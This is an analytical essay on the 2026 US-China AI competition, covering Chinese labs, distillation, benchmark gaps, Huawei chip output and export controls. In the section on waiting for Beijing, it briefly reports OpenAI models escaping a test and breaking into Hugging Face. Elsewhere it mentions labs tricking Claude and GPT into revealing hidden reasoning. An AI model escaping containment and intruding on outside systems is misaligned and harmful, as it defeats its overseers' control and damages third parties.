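Li manages products and partnerships at Z.ai, which was heading for a stock market listing, as AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu* notes, so his claim that other companies couldn't have built GLM-4.5 as efficiently needs outside evidence. He had less reason to invent awkward details, such as foreign customers' distrust. Anyone can download GLM and test its quality, but the weights don't show how many chips Z.ai used to train it, where it got them, or whether any of the training data came from American models.

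### Why Kimi K3 is so good

In the spring of 2026 Lambert visited Chinese labs with a group. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group, dates the trip to 26 April–4 May and describes interns, most of them PhD students, who stay for a year or two, have full access to data and compute, and do much of the labs' work. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, also by someone on the trip, warns that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression, a weakness such visits share with interviews. Lambert was surprised at how little outside data the labs seemed to use. By July he was hearing about new Chinese companies selling such data and labs that wanted to buy it.

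That month Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lambert and Florian Brand, who had also been on the trip, discussed it in Interconnects' *Open models recap*. Brand had been using it for his own programming and ranked it with GPT-5.4 or 5.5, which were no longer OpenAI's newest models. He found that K3 wrote simpler, more readable code but missed unusual cases that OpenAI's models caught.

Lambert was starting to think that Chinese labs get more out of each dollar. If the next generation of models cost Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion, he said hypothetically, America's greater wealth would be less of an advantage. He wasn't sure why Chinese labs might be more efficient. Talent and compute might be cheaper in China, and a Kimi engineer had told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. Brand thought focus mattered, because the labs' teams of 200 or 300 people all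 want to make one model really good and don't seem to do anything else.

The labs also had more chips than before. Lambert thought smuggling had "massively increased" over the previous six to nine months, counting the use of chips in places such as Malaysia as smuggling. Brand said LongCat, a model from the delivery company Meituan, was very likely trained only on Chinese chips. He added that Chinese labs have few customers compared with OpenAI, so they can use more of their chips for training.

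The shortage became obvious after K3's launch, when Moonshot could not keep up with demand and many users complained of errors. This fits Heim's argument that controls mainly limit how widely China can use AI. The extra chips also complicate Lambert's theory about efficiency, since outsiders can't tell how much of K3's quality came from careful spending and how much from chips the US government had tried to keep out of China.

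### The dispute over distillation

Another explanation is that Chinese labs copy American models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Lambert agrees that distillation happens. He had said in July that Chinese labs trick Claude and GPT into revealing their hidden reasoning and train on it. He also told Li that he uses the outputs of Chinese models to train his own. He doubts only that distillation explains much of the labs' success.

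Lambert thinks examples copied from a stronger model matter less than they used to. When developers refine a model, they first give it worked examples to imitate, and a stronger model's examples can help it start on a new kind of task. They then use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and Lambert thinks this second stage now matters more.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful, because Chinese labs can have American models score their own models' attempts. Lambert answered that a large run involves perhaps 20–40 million attempts, and that sending them all to the best American models would be slow and extremely expensive. This is a good objection to scoring every attempt that way, but a lab could send a small sample, or use the American models' scores to train a cheaper model as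 a scorer.

Lambert also pointed out that researchers who publish their work have repeatedly failed to get better results by using examples from a stronger model. The best open collection of examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model. That shows distillation is hard, but Chinese labs may have found methods they haven't published. Lambert said he would love them to explain how to make it work.

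He estimated that distillation gains a lab "a few months" in a specific field. That is a lot when the best Chinese model is only about three months behind, and without distillation the gap in some fields might be twice as large. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They think distillation deserves special attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to prevent.

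The agencies accused the companies of distilling on a large scale, which could be true even if Lambert is right that distillation helps little. An American official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### How many months behind?

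Raschka measures the model gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first publicly available closed model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so estimates differ partly because people make them on different dates. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

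The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. K3.1 Pro was not out yet, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. A month earlier, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cited an Epoch AI figure for the average gap in general ability of about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks models can complete, was 4.4 months.

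Lambert (2026) explains in *Podcast #21* that he uses the same method as Raschka. His July estimate of the gap was rougher, at "a couple months" for the coding tasks that many customers pay for, but he thought Claude and GPT were especially valuable for less common requests. He added that outsiders might need an extra month to get a model as large as K3 working well. He had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, but admitted that it seemed to be shrinking.

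All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Lambert, American labs prepare their models for widespread use before announcing them, while Chinese labs have usually published theirs within days of finishing. The real gap between the labs is therefore probably larger than the gap between their releases.

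A single set of tests can also mislead over several years because people design each test for the models of its time, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, including Patel, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They say nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release and K3 was 95 days behind, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it has been for people who use these models at work.

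## Schneider's position in 2026 and the evidence on it

Schneider thinks people pay too much attention to how many months behind China is in AI. He discussed this with Sebastian Mallaby in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He said the gap had fallen from 18 months when ChatGPT came out to nine, risen to twelve, and was "maybe now down to six". He preferred to watch the compute ratio, because a country's long-run gains from AI depend on "how much AI can you actually use".

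A country can steal a model's weights, copy foreign methods and pay people to label data, he said, so those advantages don't last as long as an advantage in chips. Serving a model to many users also takes far more compute than training it, a point Patel made to him in October 2023. Schneider remembered conversations around 2021 in which people already said that compute would matter most, but in February 2023 he was still asking Heim whether better algorithms might make it less important. Schneider also applies to countries what Heim told him in 2024 about labs and their AI "employees". In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a staff discussion from the same month, he said the world outside China would get "ten times more agents running around in data centers".

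### What the ratio counts

Schneider told Mallaby that the rest of the world had 10–12 times as much compute as China, both in chips produced and in access to cloud computing. These two ratios need not match, since a country that makes few chips can still rent many. Later in the interview he predicted a ratio of 10–13 to 1 for the next five years, but only for production, since he based it on how many chips TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make compared with Huawei and SMIC. The episode notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race, Key Policy Decisions* (2025) give an earlier figure of 10–15 times for an advantage "in advanced chips", which could mean chips produced or chips in use.

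Schneider credited the July figure to ChinaTalk's own calculations, which he didn't explain, and named no guest as a source. McGuire may have influenced it, since he told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China was perhaps 10 times behind in production, and possibly 50 to 100 times. If Schneider started from those estimates, he chose the cautious end of the range.

### Can Chinese labs pay for more compute?

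In the Kimi discussion, ChinaTalk staff writer Aqib Zakaria asked why the gap between US and Chinese models wasn't growing if compute matters so much. He wondered whether Chinese labs were making up the difference with chips in Malaysia, or whether believers in export controls were fooling themselves.

"It's a business model thing as much as it is a training run thing," Schneider answered. He said Anthropic was worth about a trillion dollars because it had excellent models and enough compute to sell them to many people. A Chinese lab could stay close behind for a while, but if it gave its models away, it would eventually need generous investors or the government to pay for the next ones. He told Mallaby that the revenues of Z.ai and its rival MiniMax were "like a joke" compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

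He was less sure about this than about chips. He also told Mallaby that Amazon had lost money for decades, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, might persuade investors to fund a science lab with no business plan. According to ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang, DeepSeek had raised about $7.5 billion, two-fifths of it from Liang himself. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, says that by December DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than compute to spend it on. This supports Schneider on compute but weakens his argument about business models, since the labs raised money before they had enough chips.

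Schneider accepted that open-weight models also threaten the American labs' revenue. Zakaria pointed out that if a free model is good enough for most customers, OpenAI and Anthropic might not earn enough to develop better ones. Schneider thought the labs would "figure it out". He said that the purpose of AI is to raise productivity, and that even if progress slowed, users outside China would no longer have to pay the labs' prices. Mallaby objected that an American cloud company can run K3 on its own chips, so China's chip shortage doesn't limit the model's use abroad. That is true, but it fits Schneider's view quite well, because free models are most useful to whoever has the most chips to run them.

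Schneider doubted for the same reason that China would gain much influence by giving models away. Mallaby compared the policy to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Schneider replied that the owner of a port or road can charge for it, but anyone who has downloaded a model can swap it for another. China can't easily export the chips that run the models, because it needs them at home.

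### Waiting for Beijing to worry

That week OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Schneider said he would previously have expected the labs to move people and compute into safety work whenever their models became too hard to control. He now thought someone might have to make them do it, but he had no good proposal for how. The US government's AI testing centre had an annual budget of about $10 million. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested an industry-funded regulator. Schneider worried that such a body would be too cautious, because people would blame it for any disaster, and that companies would fight any delay that made them lose their lead.

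Xi Jinping had just given a speech in favour of open models, and Schneider thought Beijing still saw AI as an ordinary technology, like the internet. The Trump administration had seen it that way too until April, when Anthropic's Mythos proved so good at hacking that officials restricted its release. No Chinese model was yet as capable. Schneider's staff described three ways China might handle one that was. Its developer could release it as usual, let defenders use it first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, or lose control of it to the state. Schneider gave the last outcome a 15% chance. He also asked some AI models, and Kimi's estimate was 45%.

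He expected Beijing to change its mind after a scare of its own, such as a Chinese model publishing secret party documents. He gave a 30% chance that safety methods would improve enough to prevent such incidents. Otherwise, he thought, the government would respond, and an agreement with the United States would be much easier and might not require a summit, because both sides would see the same problem, as they had in the global financial crisis.

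Mallaby wanted an agreement sooner. He said that an attacker has to succeed only once, and that you can't patch people against a bioweapon the way you can patch software. Schneider had no good answer on bioweapons. On hacking, he said that even with a model as good as America's, Chinese spies would have a tenth or a hundredth as many chips to run it on. This is the least convincing use of the compute ratio. Having fewer chips may limit the total number of attacks, but Zakaria estimated that an attacker could run K3 on about a dozen chips for a couple of million dollars, which a criminal gang could afford.

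### How much can Huawei make?

Schneider's ratio is probably too low for chips that China makes itself. In a 2026 projection, Epoch AI, like Patel's firm, treated HBM as Huawei's bottleneck. Epoch used SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many silicon wafers CXMT would devote to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 65–75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of a smaller supplier, XMC. After allowing for faulty memory and a five-month delay, Epoch calculated how many Ascends this memory would be enough for and converted their processing speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

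Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output that year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 197 times as much compute in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have and gets 2.7 times as much processing speed from each gigabyte. By 2028, CXMT's growth would cut the memory advantage to 11 times, but better chips would raise the advantage in speed per gigabyte to nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, its output would rise from around 1% of Nvidia's to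 11%.

Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, Schneider's main concern. By that measure, its 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, a ratio of about 32 to 1 in Nvidia's favor, still well above Schneider's range of 10–13. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2030 output could reach 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. Even then, the ratio would fall below Schneider's range only if Nvidia stopped growing between 2028 and 2030.

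The projection is not fully independent of Schneider's guests, because it uses memory production forecasts from Patel's firm. An error in those forecasts would affect both the projection and the guests' claims. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is wide, but even at its extremes, the projection has Nvidia making more than 20 times as much compute through 2028 as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

### The chips China doesn't make

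Chinese companies also use a lot of foreign chips, so the ratio of capacity in use is much harder to estimate. Nanos and colleagues support their figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China with trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Some of that trade is in ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which points to AI hardware. The public figures suggest at least $11 billion worth in 2026. These figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

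Nvidia's 72-chip rack uses about 140 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly 770,000 such chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has almost as much computing power as four H100s. The total would then equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output that year. The real number is probably lower, because many of the smuggled chips must be older. Still, smuggling may well have given China more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

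That leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If a ratio of 12 to 1 left out these chips, adding them would lower it to about 6 to 1. Schneider said his figure included cloud access, but without his calculations nobody can tell whether it included enough.

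In November 2026 Washington restricted the remote use of chips that Heim had warned about. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get one.

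The rule took effect on the day it was published, so buyers could not stockpile as they had before the HBM ban. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. These companies could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, which would be more useful for inference than for a large training run.

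If the government enforces the rule, the ratio of compute in use should rise towards the much higher ratio of chips produced. Schneider said in July that Chinese labs could turn money into compute "if America keeps letting them". His view now depends more on enforcement than on what Huawei does.

### Huang and Mueller

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls do more harm than good. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" that had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 he added that China has enough energy to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

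Patel had accepted part of this a year earlier, when he said China could afford the electricity for Huawei's 384-chip machine. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next machine. But electricity doesn't solve Huawei's shortage of chips. McGuire told Schneider that putting 15,000 chips in one system hardly matters if Huawei can build only four such systems. Epoch AI also doubts that the largest machines will perform as well as their total speed suggests, because data moving between distant chips shares congested links.

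In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues more broadly that the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers, so the United States is creating the rival it fears. He thinks American AI labs support the controls partly to protect themselves from competition. He also says that controls on compute can work only if they keep spreading to more of the digital economy. The November rule is a good example of this spread, because controls that began with a list of chips now require Washington to know who rents computers in Brazil.

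Schneider answers that China would rather make its own chips anyway. Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but Schneider thought Beijing was willing to go without American chips for as long as it took to replace them. Mueller himself mentions that Beijing discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips and that it set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2024. It was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, well before the controls.

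McGuire's history of Huawei is a stronger reply. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by McGuire's account Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, when its new one was substantially worse. So far the controls have weakened Huawei. Mueller could still be right in the long run, because the controls push Chinese labs to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI describes how labs that have to use Ascends could find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, as American labs do for Nvidia.

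### Who gets to argue with Schneider

Most of Schneider's regular guests on chips favour controls. Heim, Patel, Allen and McGuire have argued for keeping or tightening them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came on ChinaTalk in 2025 to discuss how to update the controls after DeepSeek's R1, and the company's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, appeared that October. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and benefits if they are short of chips, whatever other reasons it has for supporting controls.

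The guests disagree with each other, and Schneider often supplies the objections, as he did on smuggling and stolen models. Miller and Zakaria came closest to scepticism. Miller asked why chips were cheap to rent in China, and Zakaria asked whether compute mattered as much as everyone said. Both were asking whether the controls work, and neither argued that the United States should drop them. Zixuan Li of Z.ai represented a Chinese lab but spoke mainly about how it builds and sells its models.

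In his December 2025 interview, Schneider discussed why the expert consensus opposes selling advanced chips to China. The consensus may look stronger to him than it is if he mostly talks to people who share it. Ben Thompson's Stratechery, for example, called Trump's approval of H200 sales "A Good Decision".

This probably hasn't misled him much about Huawei, since production estimates can be checked and the forecasts all put it far behind. It matters more when judging whether the controls justify the harm they do to other countries and to American companies. Schneider would learn more about that harm from Mueller, or from one of the Southeast Asian data-centre operators trying to sell their Nvidia chips, than from another chip analyst.
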